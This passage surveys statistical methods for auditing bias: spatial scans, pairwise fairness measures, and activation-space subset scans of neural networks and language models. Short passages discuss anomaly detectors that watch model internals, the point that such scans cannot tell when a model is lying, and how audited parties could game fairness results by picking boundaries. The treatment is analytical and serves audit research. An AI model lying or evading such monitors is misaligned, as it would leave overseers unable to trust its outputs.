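The usual alternative to a scan is to divide the map into districts and compare their rates, but the result then depends on how the map is divided. Openshaw named this the modifiable areal unit problem in 1979. In *Position*, Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) distinguish the zonal effect, where redrawing the boundaries changes the result, from the scale effect, where making the units larger or smaller changes it.

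The slides by Sacharidis and colleagues illustrate the zonal effect with 16 outcomes on a square:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | X | X | O | O |
| Row 2 | X | O | X | O |
| Row 3 | X | X | O | O |
| Row 4 | X | X | O | O |

If X marks a refusal, then with a boundary down the middle, seven of the eight people on the left were refused and one of the eight on the right. With a boundary across the middle, four of the eight people in each half were refused, so the disparity disappears.

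The scale effect can hide a disparity in the same way. Suppose the overall approval rate on a large map is 62%, and a neighbourhood with 200 applicants has a rate of 40%. The neighbourhood scores about 20, well above the mortgage scan's threshold of 9.6. If a larger district combines it with 800 applicants who have the average rate, the district's rate is 57.6% and its score is about 4, below the threshold.

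Someone could exploit this. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *B-Fair*, cite work by He and colleagues in which a model could be made to give very different fairness results under different divisions of the map without losing accuracy. An audit result based on one set of districts is therefore weak evidence, especially if the company under audit chose the districts.

One response, from Xie and colleagues, is to divide the map into rectangles in many ways, measure how much the rate varies between rectangles each time, and take the mean of these variances. A lower mean is supposed to indicate a fairer system. Sacharidis and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets of 10,000 outcomes. In the first, every outcome had a 50% chance of being positive, but the locations were unevenly spread across Florida. In the second, the locations were evenly spread, and the left half of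 the map had twice as many positive outcomes as the right. The fair dataset got the worse value, 0.0522 against 0.0431, whereas the scan classified both datasets correctly.

The average fails because sparse rectangles vary so much by chance. With a true rate of 50%, the observed rate typically varies by 22 percentage points among five people but by only 2 points among 500. In the mortgage data, the 50 cells that contributed most to the measure all had very few applications, every one of them refused. The largest was a cell in Iowa with five refusals. Its Bernoulli score is about 4.8, half of what significance required. (Sacharidis and colleagues give 0.96, which is the score for a single refusal.)

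A scan avoids relying on one division because it can test small and large regions, in many positions, all together. But it can still miss a neighbourhood that none of its regions fits. The mortgage data also contain no locations more precise than a census tract, so no choice of regions could reveal a disparity between two streets in the same tract. Saxena and colleagues recommend repeating an audit with several plausible sets of boundaries and scales and reporting how the results vary.

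### When places differ for legitimate reasons

Approval rates can differ between places because applicants' incomes, debts and credit histories differ. The mortgage scan included none of these, so it could not distinguish a lender that penalises a neighbourhood from one that applies the same income rule everywhere. Sacharidis and colleagues partly accept this, since they leave the auditor to investigate whether the differences in flagged regions are justified.

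Saxena and colleagues make a related legal objection. US law allows decisions based on location alone, so a finding about location alone may have little practical use. A link to a protected characteristic such as race would matter, and they criticise earlier work for not checking for one. They give good reasons to expect such a link. For example, ProPublica found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than drivers with the same risk in mostly white ones. But a scan that uses only locations and decisions cannot detect the link.

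A follow-up by Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi (2025), *Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework*, compares pairs of regions instead of comparing each region with the rest of the map. According to *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026), the method summarises the protected and non-protected attributes of the people in each cell. It then pairs cells that are similar in the non-protected attributes but different in the protected one, and uses a modified Bernoulli score to find pairs with substantially different outcomes.

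Suppose two districts each have 400 applicants with similar finances. The lender approves 70% in the mostly white district and 58% in the mostly Black one, against 62% overall. An ordinary scan gives the mostly Black district a score of 1.3, because its rate is close to the average. Comparing the two districts directly gives a score of 6.3. If an auditor had chosen this pair in advance, the p-value would be about 0.0004. But 5,000 cells form about 12.5 million pairs, so a search over pairs needs a much higher score threshold unless few pairs pass the similarity rules.

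The comparison is a reasonable answer to the objection, but the auditor has to decide which attributes are legitimate and how similar two cells must be. Lettich and colleagues point out that these choices may require detailed knowledge of the field. Comparing cells by their averages can also mislead. Suppose two districts both have an average income of $60,000. Everyone in the first earns that amount, while half of the people in the second earn $20,000 and half earn $100,000. A lender that approves everyone earning over $50,000 would approve all of the first district and half of the second. An auditor who has individual records can avoid this problem by comparing individuals, as Conditional Bias Scan does.

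Lettich and colleagues note that someone could still hide a disparity by redrawing boundaries to merge an affected area with fair neighbouring ones. They also criticise the follow-up for not measuring how often the method detects a bias or how accurately it locates one.

### The places a person frequents

Places other than home can also reveal something about a person, so Lettich and colleagues extend the scan to activity spaces, the sets of places where people regularly spend time. In their example, a lender approves 40% of the people who frequent a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, compared with 60% of everyone else. The approval rate for each place by itself may not be unusual.

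The method identifies stops in records of people's movements. In the experiments, a stop meant staying within 50 metres of a point for at least ten minutes. The program lays a grid over the map and keeps the eight cells in which each person stopped on the most days. Each of the 255 non-empty subsets of a person's eight cells defines a group of everyone who frequents all the cells in that subset. The program scores every group that has at least one member, then tests the highest score by shuffling the model's decisions among people 999 times. It uses 40 grids, with eight cell sizes from 50 to 1,000 metres and five positions for each.

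Lettich and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated people moving around part of Atlanta for ten days. They planted a bias against people who stopped in certain areas, which they created by rotating, moving and resizing census districts. They made 1,000 datasets for each of 21 settings. In the standard setting, the bias affected about 400 people who frequented two areas and changed their rate of positive decisions by 40 percentage points.

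The following results combine the significant groups from all 40 grids. The last two columns cover only the datasets in which the scan detected a bias.

| Planted gap | Datasets with bias detected | Share of affected people flagged | Share of flagged people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 45.1% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| 30 points | 94.2% | 81.6% | 35.2% |
| 40 points | 99.8% | 92.6% | 19.3% |
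| 60 points | 100% | 99.3% | 6.5% |

When the bias was stronger, the scan was better at detecting it but worse at identifying the people affected. With a gap of 40 points, these averages correspond to roughly 1,900 flagged people, of whom only about 370 were affected.

This happens because a strong bias makes many overlapping groups significant. Suppose 400 people have an approval rate of 20% instead of 60%, and a candidate group contains all of them plus 600 unaffected people. The whole group has a rate of 44% and scores about 52, so the scan flags everyone in it. The same can happen with the overlapping squares in the mortgage scan. An auditor should investigate the significant regions without assuming that every resident is worse off.

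Cell size involved a similar trade-off. Cells of 400 to 800 metres usually detected the most biases, because they gathered more of the affected people into one group. Cells of 50 to 200 metres flagged fewer unaffected people, but they could split an affected area into pieces too small to be significant. Small cells detected a bias more often than large ones when it involved a single compact area, but less often when it involved two or three areas.

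Lettich and colleagues suggest using all the grids to decide whether there is a bias, then large cells to find the general area and small cells to narrow it down. This is sensible as long as the p-value comes from the first step. In one example with two planted biases, the strategy led to three areas that roughly covered the four places involved.

All the datasets contained a planted bias, so these experiments do not show how often the scan raises a false alarm. Apart from the planted biases, the simulated decisions were unrelated to where people went. Real people's routines depend on income, work and family, all of which may legitimately affect a decision, so the objection about legitimate differences applies to routines at least as strongly as to home addresses.

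### Deciding what a fair map looks like

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (November 2026), the simulated-city study that found problems with borrowed thresholds, also measured what happens when an audit ignores legitimate clustering. Jafta and colleagues used a pairwise measure rather than a scan. It compares pairs of people who are similar in merit, meaning the features that should affect the decision, after removing the part of those features that location explains.

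A pair counts against the system if the person living where the protected group is more common gets the bad outcome and the other person does not. It counts for more if the two people are more alike and if their areas differ more. For a pair i and j, let w be the weight for similarity and π the protected group's share of the population where each person lives. Let Δ be 1 if the pair counts against the system and 0 otherwise. The measure is

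T = Σ w |πᵢ − πⱼ| Δ / Σ w

Even a fair system scores above zero by chance. Suppose two equally qualified people each have a 50% chance of refusal, and the protected group makes up 70% of one person's area and 30% of the other's. A quarter of the time, the person in the first area is refused and the other is approved, so this pair contributes (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.25 = 0.1 on average. The auditor therefore needs to know what a fair system would score in the same city.

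Auditing decisions by place requires a declared fair world, a description of how outcomes may vary in a fair system. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 people in which the protected group was concentrated in some areas. Outcomes also clustered for reasons unrelated to merit or to the protected group, such as local risks. They judged such cities against several fair worlds. The simplest allowed outcomes to depend only on merit. Others also let outcomes vary smoothly by location, using a surface built from a grid of points. A 2 × 2 grid allowed only broad trends across the city, and larger grids allowed more local variation.

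| Declared fair world | Fair cities wrongly flagged | Unfair cities detected |
|---|---|---|
| Merit only | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Merit and a 2 × 2 surface | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| Merit and a 3 × 3 surface | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| Merit and a 5 × 5 surface | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| True fair probabilities | 5.3% | 73.4% |

The merit-only audit wrongly flagged 15.9% of fair cities, about three times the intended 5%. In some of these cities, bad outcomes happened to cluster where the protected group lived, and the audit flagged this as discrimination. More flexible surfaces reduced these errors, but they could also hide real discrimination that followed where the protected group lived. Auditors could not use the method in the last row in practice, because it requires knowing the fair probabilities.

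Auditors cannot tell from the data how much variation is legitimate. Jafta and colleagues contrast flood insurance, where location affects the real risk, with a credit score that is lower just because someone lives in a poor neighbourhood. They want a regulator to fix the permitted scale of variation before anyone examines the outcomes, and the auditor to also report the verdicts under slightly coarser and finer scales. Otherwise someone could choose the scale that gives the verdict they want.

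The borrowed threshold failed because it came from fair cities without legitimate clustering. When the audit knew people's true merit and the protected group's true geography, the false alarm rate was 21.0%, and calibrating on each city's own population cut it to 6.2%. When the audit had to estimate both, calibration cut the rate from 9.2% to 3.4%.

For example, a fair city scored 0.0468, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 but below 0.0508, the 95th percentile of the scores its own geography would produce under a fair system. An unfair city scored 0.0405, below the borrowed threshold but above its own 95th percentile of 0.0396. Even after calibration, the realistic audit missed most unfair cities, so a city that passes may well be unfair.

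### Scans that allow no spatial variation

The mortgage scan's null hypothesis is stricter than the merit-only fair world because it requires the same approval rate everywhere, whatever the applicants' merits. Jafta and colleagues argue that when legitimate clustering exists, the rejection rate of such a test measures the strength of that clustering instead of unfairness. A scan's false alarm rate could easily be higher than 15.9%, though that figure is not an estimate of it. Their measure responds to legitimate clustering only when it coincides with the protected group's geography, while a scan searches for clustering of any kind.

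More data makes this problem worse. In cities of 400, 800 and 1,600 people, the merit-only audit flagged 11.0%, 16.4% and 21.4% of fair systems. In a scan of the mortgage data, even small differences would be significant. With a threshold of 9.6 and an overall approval rate of 62%, a region with 1,000 applications needs a difference of about 6.7 percentage points, and a region with 8,000 needs about 2.4. Ordinary income differences between parts of the United States could produce gaps that large. The 59 significant cells are therefore good evidence that approval rates vary by place, but weak evidence of unfair lending.

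An auditor can make the null hypothesis more realistic by estimating each applicant's approval probability from legitimate features and using it as the baseline, much as Kulldorff's scan adjusts for age. If legitimate causes are missing from the data, the auditor can add a smooth surface like the one Jafta and colleagues use. But a surface that lets approval rates vary freely over distances of 50 kilometres will largely absorb a bias against a whole city of that size, and the scan can then find only more local biases.

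## Scanning neural networks and language models

Bias Scan needs a predicted probability and an outcome for each record, and many systems provide neither. A language model returns text, and the activations inside a neural network are numbers with no agreed correct value. An auditor can still check whether some of these numbers are unusual compared with numbers from data believed to be normal. *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) introduced a scan that makes this comparison for any table of data.

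One example is a smuggler who hollows out pineapples and fills them with drugs. Each shipment is slightly too heavy, but not enough to stand out alone, although a group of heavy pineapple shipments from the same country might. The scan therefore searches for a set of records and a set of attributes together, in this case the smuggler's shipments and their weight.

### Scoring a table of p-values

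The scan first replaces each value with an empirical p-value, the share of reference values at least as extreme. As in a randomisation test, if 19 of 999 reference values are at least as high as the one under test, its p-value is 0.02. When nothing is unusual, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original values, so the method is called nonparametric.

For a categorical attribute such as port or shipping line, a value is extreme if it is improbable given the record's other attributes. McFowland and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the reference records. Ties are common, so each value gets a range of p-values. If 2 of 99 reference records have a lower probability and 7 have the same probability, the range is 0.02 to 0.10. At a threshold of 0.05, the value counts as 0.375 of a small p-value because 37.5% of the range lies below the threshold.

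Let N be the number of p-values in a subset S, and N_α the number at or below a threshold α. If nothing is unusual, N_α should be about αN. The general score is

F(S) = the maximum over α of φ(α, N_α, N)

where φ is a convex function that increases with N_α and decreases with N and α. McFowland and colleagues tried two versions. With r = N_α/N, and counting only subsets where r is above α, they are

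Berk–Jones: N × [r log(r/α) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − α))]

Higher Criticism: (N_α − αN) / √(αN(1 − α))

The Berk–Jones version has the same form as the Bernoulli odds score when everyone has the same predicted probability, with α replacing that probability.

In this small table, the rows are inputs to a network and the columns are four of its nodes:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
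| Input A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Input B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Input C | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Input D | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

At α = 0.05, the whole table has 9 small p-values out of 16 and a Berk–Jones score of 16.4. The search alternates between rows and columns:

1. With all four nodes included, it ranks the inputs by their number of small p-values. A and C have three each, B has two and D has one. The top three score highest, at 16.5.
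2. With those three inputs fixed, it ranks the nodes. Nodes 1 and 2 have three small p-values each, node 4 has two and node 3 has none. Nodes 1, 2 and 4 score highest, at 20.9.
3. It ranks the inputs again using only those nodes. The best three are still A, B and C, so the search stops.

In the final subset, 8 of the 9 p-values are small. Other thresholds give lower scores. For a fixed α, the linear-time subset scanning property holds for both the rows and the columns. As in the multidimensional subset scan, the search can still stop at a local optimum, so McFowland and colleagues used 50 random restarts.

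The two versions of the score, Berk–Jones and Higher Criticism, can rank the same groups differently. Two p-values of 0.001 score 13.8 with Berk–Jones and 44.7 with Higher Criticism. A hundred p-values, 30 of them below 0.1, score 15.4 with Berk–Jones and 6.7 with Higher Criticism. Berk–Jones therefore ranks the large group with milder deviations above the small group with extreme ones, and Higher Criticism reverses the order. An auditor looking for a modest effect on many people would normally choose Berk–Jones.

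McFowland and colleagues tested the scan by altering one attribute in a group of ten similar records among 1,000 shipping records. They measured how well each method ranked the altered records above the normal ones, with 100% for a perfect ranking. The scan averaged 76.9% with the Berk–Jones statistic and 52.3% with Higher Criticism, while a method that judged each record separately averaged 18.8%. An earlier group-based method identified the affected patients better than the scan in simulated anthrax attacks (74.3% against 63.8%), but it took about a week to process a single set of 10,000 shipping records.

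Both formulas treat the p-values as independent, so correlated columns can inflate the score, as dependent outcomes do in Bias Scan. Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018) warn in *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* that subset scans perform worse on correlated data for this reason. A randomisation test can still be valid if it builds each simulated dataset from whole reference records, because this keeps the correlations between columns.

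### Scans of a network's activations

A neural network passes each input through layers of nodes, and each node produces a number called an activation. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) scanned tables of activations, with a row for each image and a column for each node, to find computer-generated images. It used real images as the reference.

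In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), Rateike, Cintas and colleagues applied the scan to two older language models, BERT and the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT. They fed the models true statements, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya", and false ones, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". The reference set contained only true statements. Each of ten test sets had 800 statements, 80 of them false.

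False statements could push activations up or down, so Rateike and colleagues looked for both in two ways. First, they combined a scan for high activations with a scan for low ones. Second, they scanned for extremes of either kind three times, removing the flagged statements after each scan. For comparison, they trained a classifier on labelled true and false statements about other topics.

| Model and layer | Method | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
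|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 12 | Classifier | 33.5% | 0.128 | 0.428 |
| | High and low scans | 69.5% | 0.065 | 0.465 |
| | Three two-sided scans | 45.9% | 0.085 | 0.392 |
| OPT, layer 20 | Classifier | 22.5% | 0.330 | 0.742 |
| | High and low scans | 13.4% | 0.450 | 0.605 |
| | Three two-sided scans | 47.9% | 0.160 | 0.734 |
| OPT, layer 24 | Classifier | 27.5% | 0.274 | 0.752 |
| | High and low scans | 7.6% | 0.693 | 0.418 |
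| | Three two-sided scans | 47.1% | 0.149 | 0.685 |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 0.10, so neither scan found anything useful in this layer of BERT. In layer 20 of OPT, the high and low scans flagged about 107 statements, of which 48 were false. The classifier flagged about 180, of which 59 were false.

Rateike and colleagues conclude that the scan performs about as well as the classifier without needing examples of false statements. That is fair for the better of the two scans, but the scan had true statements about cities as its reference, whereas the classifier had not been trained on the topic. Precision also depended heavily on the choice of scan. In layer 24, it was 0.693 with one, though this varied widely between test sets, and 0.149 with the other. An auditor without labels would not know which scan to trust. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that a failure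 to find the false statements is also ambiguous, because the model may not encode the difference between true and false statements or the scan may have missed it.

The method also does not detect lying. The researchers supplied the statements, and *Microsaccade Inspired Probing* (2025) explains that a false answer usually counts as a lie only if the model can give the true answer when questioned.

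Few newer studies scan activations this way. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) looked for nodes in Llama 3 8B that respond to 14 "personas", such as political conservatism or utilitarianism. Precision ranged from 0.78 to almost 1 when the scan separated statements that fit a persona from statements that did not. It was only 0.42 to 0.63 for nine of the 14 personas when the scan had to separate one persona from others on the same topic. Another model wrote and labelled the statements, so even the good results measure agreement with how that model portrays a conservative or a utilitarian.

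The columns are also hard to interpret. An auditor who finds a problem among women under 25 knows whom to ask about it, but a list of node numbers doesn't identify anyone to ask. In the Llama study, 719 of the 4,096 nodes in the last layer appeared in the results for all five ethical personas, and each persona had only 15 to 57 nodes that no other ethical persona shared, so it would usually be a mistake to name a node after the persona used to find it.

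### Anomalous is not the same as biased

An anomalous subset differs from the reference data, but it is not necessarily biased, which would mean it gets worse treatment than some standard of fairness requires. For example, if the reference prompts are all in standard English, prompts in another dialect may produce unusual activations even when the answers are equally good. The scan can also miss a bias that is already present in the reference data, such as consistently worse advice to women.

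EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a test of anomaly detectors in which a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the prompt contained the name "Alice" or "Bob". The researchers made the task harder by using many names. A detector could also flag harmless role-play as anomalous if its reference set was collected from a model in its usual assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas.

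To show bias, an auditor has to connect the flagged inputs to what the model did with them. For a language model, that means grading its answers. Grading also works for commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see.

### Scanning graded answers

The auditor builds a table with one row per prompt. The attributes might be the topic, the dialect and any identity the user states, and the outcome is whether the answer failed. The multidimensional subset scan can search this table for the combination of attribute values with the most excess failures. If the model gives a confidence for each answer, the auditor can use it as the predicted probability and run Bias Scan. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes how opposite errors in different subgroups can cancel at every level of confidence, which is the kind of miscalibration Bias Scan is designed to find.

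Without a confidence, the auditor has to choose the expected failure rate. Take 4,000 prompts, divided equally between two topics and two dialects:

| Failure rate | Standard English | Other dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5% | 10% |
| Law | 10% | 15% |

When compared with the overall failure rate of 10%, legal questions in the other dialect score 12.2, the highest of any subgroup, and the users who ask them do get the worst service. But each attribute adds five percentage points by itself. If the auditor adds the separate effects, the expected rate is 15% and the score is zero. If the auditor multiplies the odds instead, the expected rate is 19% and the subgroup does better than expected. The auditor should decide before the scan whether to look for the users who get the worst answers or for combinations that themselves cause extra failures.

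Few published audits run a subset scan on graded answers. The closest recent work either tests a list of candidates or searches for bad answers without a baseline. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) takes the second approach, describing a search that combines prompt attributes, has a model write matching prompts, and keeps the prompts whose answers break a rule most seriously. This is a good way to find failures, but a collection of the worst answers doesn't show that any combination of attributes leads to failure unusually often.

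In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer personality and mental health questions about 10,000 invented Indian people, described by gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. They tested all 738 sufficiently common pairs of identities. Many audits flag a pair if the model's answers about it are further from the average than its answers about either identity alone. They show that two separate effects can produce this result. If a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression, it will place Muslim women five points from the average (by Pythagoras), even though the combination has no additional effect.

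On simulated data with no such interactions, that criterion flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset when the test shuffled identities among people. Shuffling also removes the separate effects, so it tests the wrong null hypothesis. Rahul and colleagues instead predicted each person's answers from the sum of the separate effects and randomised only the residuals, which cut the false flags to 0.09 per dataset. On the real answers of 13 open models, their method flagged 3.0% of pairs, against 7.1% for the usual criterion. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation were the most prominent in every model. These results show differences in how models describe people and do not measure harm. When the simulated answers were rounded to whole numbers on a short scale, as questionnaire answers are, the method raised a false flag in 20% of datasets.

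Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, graded answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested whether listed properties of the questions predicted errors, using half of the examples to select patterns and the other half to check them. In 160 artificial questions about linked tables, the model's error rate was 65% when getting from a project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. The method confirmed six patterns there, five of them versions of this one. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, but those samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of those sizes, the method detected a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time.

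Auditors of language models can get held-out data more easily than auditors of loans can. If a scan flags a combination, they can write several hundred new prompts with it and grade the answers. They can also change only the identity in otherwise identical prompts. When Rahul and colleagues did this, the interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation reappeared in all 13 open models. Twelve of them also showed an interaction between caste and class, which the main sample had too little data to test.

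### Errors in the grades and the attributes

Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so auditors often use another model. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), for example, a model scores each answer for bias from 0 to 99. A scan of these grades cannot separate the grader's bias from that of the model under audit. Suppose the model fails on 10% of prompts in every dialect, and the grader catches all of these failures but also rejects 5% of good answers in standard English and 15% in another dialect. The recorded failure rates are then 14.5% and 23.5%. With 1,000 prompts in the second dialect, this false gap gets a scan score of 28, high enough to pass most significance tests.

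It is unclear how often graders err in this way. In one dataset in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model's labels differed from those of Black evaluators 38% of the time and from those of other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time, but none of the study's 21 tests for such gaps was significant after a Bonferroni correction. An auditor should have people regrade a random sample of answers from inside and outside the flagged subgroup, without showing them the automatic grades.

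Repeated answers can also create false findings. Language models may answer the same prompt differently each time, and *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its runs to measure this inconsistency. But answers to the same prompt are not independent, and treating ten identical answers to each prompt as separate results would multiply a subgroup's score by ten. The auditor must either keep each prompt's answers together in the simulation or reduce them to one result per prompt. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses about two billion data points, similarly averages the scores for each person or organisation named in the prompts before running any tests.

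Models often assign the prompts' attributes too, such as dialect, and random labeling errors hide real failures. If 100 prompts in a dialect have a 30% failure rate, against an expected 10%, the group scores 15.4. If 40 of the 100 prompts labeled as that dialect are really standard English with the usual 10% rate, the group's failure rate falls to 22% and its score to 6.2.

Labels based on the model's failures are worse, because they can create a pattern. One method in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) gives a model all the wrongly answered questions and asks it what they have in common. This is useful for generating ideas, but testing those ideas on the same questions repeats the preselection bias of the early cancer investigations. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), the model that proposes attributes is given only the prompts, not the answers. Repantis and colleagues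 do use errors to propose attributes, but only errors on examples outside both halves of the audit.

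## Choosing between scanning and other subgroup searches

An auditor can look for a badly treated subgroup with a scan or with other methods, which search different collections of groups and rank them by different measures. Some of these other methods return a short description of the subgroup, while others return only a list of flagged records or a corrected model.

### Regressions and trees fitted to the errors

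The simplest alternative is to fit a regression to the residuals, each person's outcome minus their predicted probability. Someone with a predicted default probability of 0.2 who defaults has a residual of 0.8. If the model is calibrated in every subgroup, no combination of attributes predicts the residuals. A lasso regression with a term for each combination should then drop nearly all its terms, and any that remain point to possible bias. But each term has its own coefficient, so a bias spread over eight combinations appears as eight weak effects.

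A decision tree splits the records on the attribute that best separates high residuals from low ones, then splits each part again. The groups are easy to read, but Zhang and Neill point out that an early split can cut a biased subgroup in two. A tree can also miss a pattern that no single split reveals. In the earlier example, young women and older men had more defaults than expected, and the other two groups had fewer. Splitting by sex gives 44 defaults among 200 women and 48 among 200 men, and splitting by age gives the same two numbers. Neither difference is significant, so a tree limited to significant splits would stop there, and unlike a scan it has no random restarts.

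Trees do have an advantage with continuous attributes. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method that psychologists use to find test questions that are unfairly hard for some groups. To test for bias by age, the program sorts people by age and keeps a running total of their residuals, after subtracting the average residual from each. With Rᵢ for the residual of person i in this order, R̄ for the average and σ for the standard deviation, the test statistic is

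S = max over k of |Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) for i = 1 to k| / (σ√n)

In a large sample with no bias by age, S exceeds 1.358 5% of the time, however many possible cut points there are. Suppose 1,600 people under 30 all have a predicted default probability of 0.2. If 120 of the 400 people aged 18 to 21 default, and 240 of the other 1,200 do, S reaches about 1.80 at the boundary between 21 and 22. Unlike with a scan, the auditor does not need to choose that boundary beforehand.

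FairTree also tests the squared residuals, to find groups whose predictions are right on average but have unusually large errors. This works better for numerical scores, such as essay marks, than for yes-or-no outcomes, because a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 0.5 varies more than one with a probability of 0.05, even when the model predicts both probabilities correctly.

### Auditing as a learning problem

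GerryFair, the method of Kearns and colleagues, tries to predict a classifier's labels from the protected attributes alone. Suppose half of all people get a positive label, but the rate is 70% in a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Guessing "positive" for that group and "negative" for everyone else is right 58% of the time. Conversely, any rule that is right more than half the time picks out a group with an unusually high rate of positive labels.

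Kearns and colleagues base their hardness result on the link between auditing and agnostic learning. Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts labels nearly as well as the best rule in a fixed family, without assuming that any rule in the family is perfect. They prove that a fast, reliable auditor for a family of groups could be used to do a weak form of agnostic learning quickly and reliably, and vice versa. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast, reliable method for this kind of learning exists, even for simple families such as groups defined by a list of yes-or-no attributes that members must all have. Therefore, no fast auditing method can be reliable on every dataset.

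The theorem covers gaps in positive labels and false positives, not the scan's score, but a scan is not guaranteed to find the best subgroup either. This limitation matters most when there are many attributes. A computer can score all 923,521 subgroups in a table with four attributes of five values each, so it needs no restarts. With ten such attributes, the auditor has to accept either an answer that may not be the best or a search that may take impractically long.

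GerryFair's auditor searches for subgroups approximately. It uses linear regression to score each person by a weighted sum of their attributes, then flags everyone above a cut-off. This can capture a disparity that grows gradually with age, but the flagged group may combine parts of several subgroups and have no short description.

GerryFair also measures unfairness differently. It multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate. A scan gives more weight to large gaps, so it can rank groups in a different order. Suppose 20% of 20,000 people get a positive label:

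| Group | Rate | GerryFair's measure | Scan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people | 22% | 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 | 6.1 |
| 100 people | 40% | 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001 | 10.5 |

GerryFair ranks the large group first because its disparity involves 100 extra labels, compared with 20 in the small group. This order suits an auditor who cares most about total harm.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, apply a similar idea to predicted probabilities. With f(x) for the prediction and y(x) for the outcome, a model is multiaccurate if

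average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α

for every function c in a chosen family. If c is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the left side is the subgroup's share of the population times its average overestimate.

The Multiaccuracy Boost algorithm fits a regression or tree to the model's errors, adjusts the predictions slightly, and repeats until the fitted function captures too little error to correct. It needs only the model's predictions and a fairly small set of records with known outcomes. It can improve accuracy for groups such as Black women even without data on race or sex, if other features are correlated with them. This makes it a good choice for repairing a model, but it doesn't return a named subgroup for an auditor to report.

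### Listing every slice

Slice finders search for subgroups in which a model performs badly, mainly to help developers debug it. A slice is a group that shares one value for each attribute it names, such as women under 25 in the North. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, which uses either a decision tree or a search that starts with single attribute values and adds more.

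SliceLine, a faster successor, works level by level. According to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), it first scores slices defined by one value, using a combination of size and average error, then moves on to pairs and longer combinations. It skips any slice below a minimum size, along with everything inside that slice. If the minimum is 100 and the table has only 80 women under 25, the program does not check women under 25 in the North. DivExplorer uses the same shortcut, which *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes as standard in searches for frequent combinations.

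These searches can guarantee finding the best slice within their limits on size and length. But four attributes with five values each give only 6⁴ = 1,296 slices, counting the whole population, compared with 923,521 subgroups for the scan. A bias against young women in both the North and the South is split between two slices, each with only part of the evidence.

High error is also different from bias. SliceLine's original error measure is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. For a perfectly calibrated model, this error averages 0.5 among people with a predicted probability of 0.5, and 0.095 among those with 0.05. SliceLine would treat the first group as a weakness of the model, but Bias Scan would have no bias to find in either group.

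### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, find the worst slice without listing them all. They compare two sets of people, such as approved and refused applicants, and define the maximum subgroup discrepancy as

MSD = max over slices S of |share of S among the approved − share of S among the refused|

Some subgroup searches use integer programming, which optimises over yes-or-no choices, to find the best subgroup. Each choice is whether to include a particular attribute value in the subgroup's description, and a person belongs to the subgroup only if they match every included value. The solver divides the possible descriptions into branches and discards any branch that cannot beat the best subgroup found so far. When no branches remain, that subgroup is guaranteed to be the best.

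The solver almost always finished within ten minutes on US census data with up to 14 protected attributes and more than five billion subgroups. The exceptions were 13 runs on three datasets with both many attributes and many records.

The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* runs this search and returns the subgroup with its discrepancy. In the toolkit's example, a model approves the same share of every race and every age group but refuses all "Blue" people aged 0 to 18. The reported discrepancy of 0.111 is the difference between this subgroup's share of all refusals (one in nine) and its share of all approvals (zero), not an 11-point gap in approval rates.

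Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove that MSD picks the same worst subgroup as GerryFair's measure for positive labels, if both search the same groups. For any subgroup,

discrepancy = GerryFair's measure / (share approved × share refused)

The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so dividing by it does not change the ranking. In the example with 20,000 people, dividing by 0.2 × 0.8 gives discrepancies of 0.031 for the large group and 0.006 for the small one.

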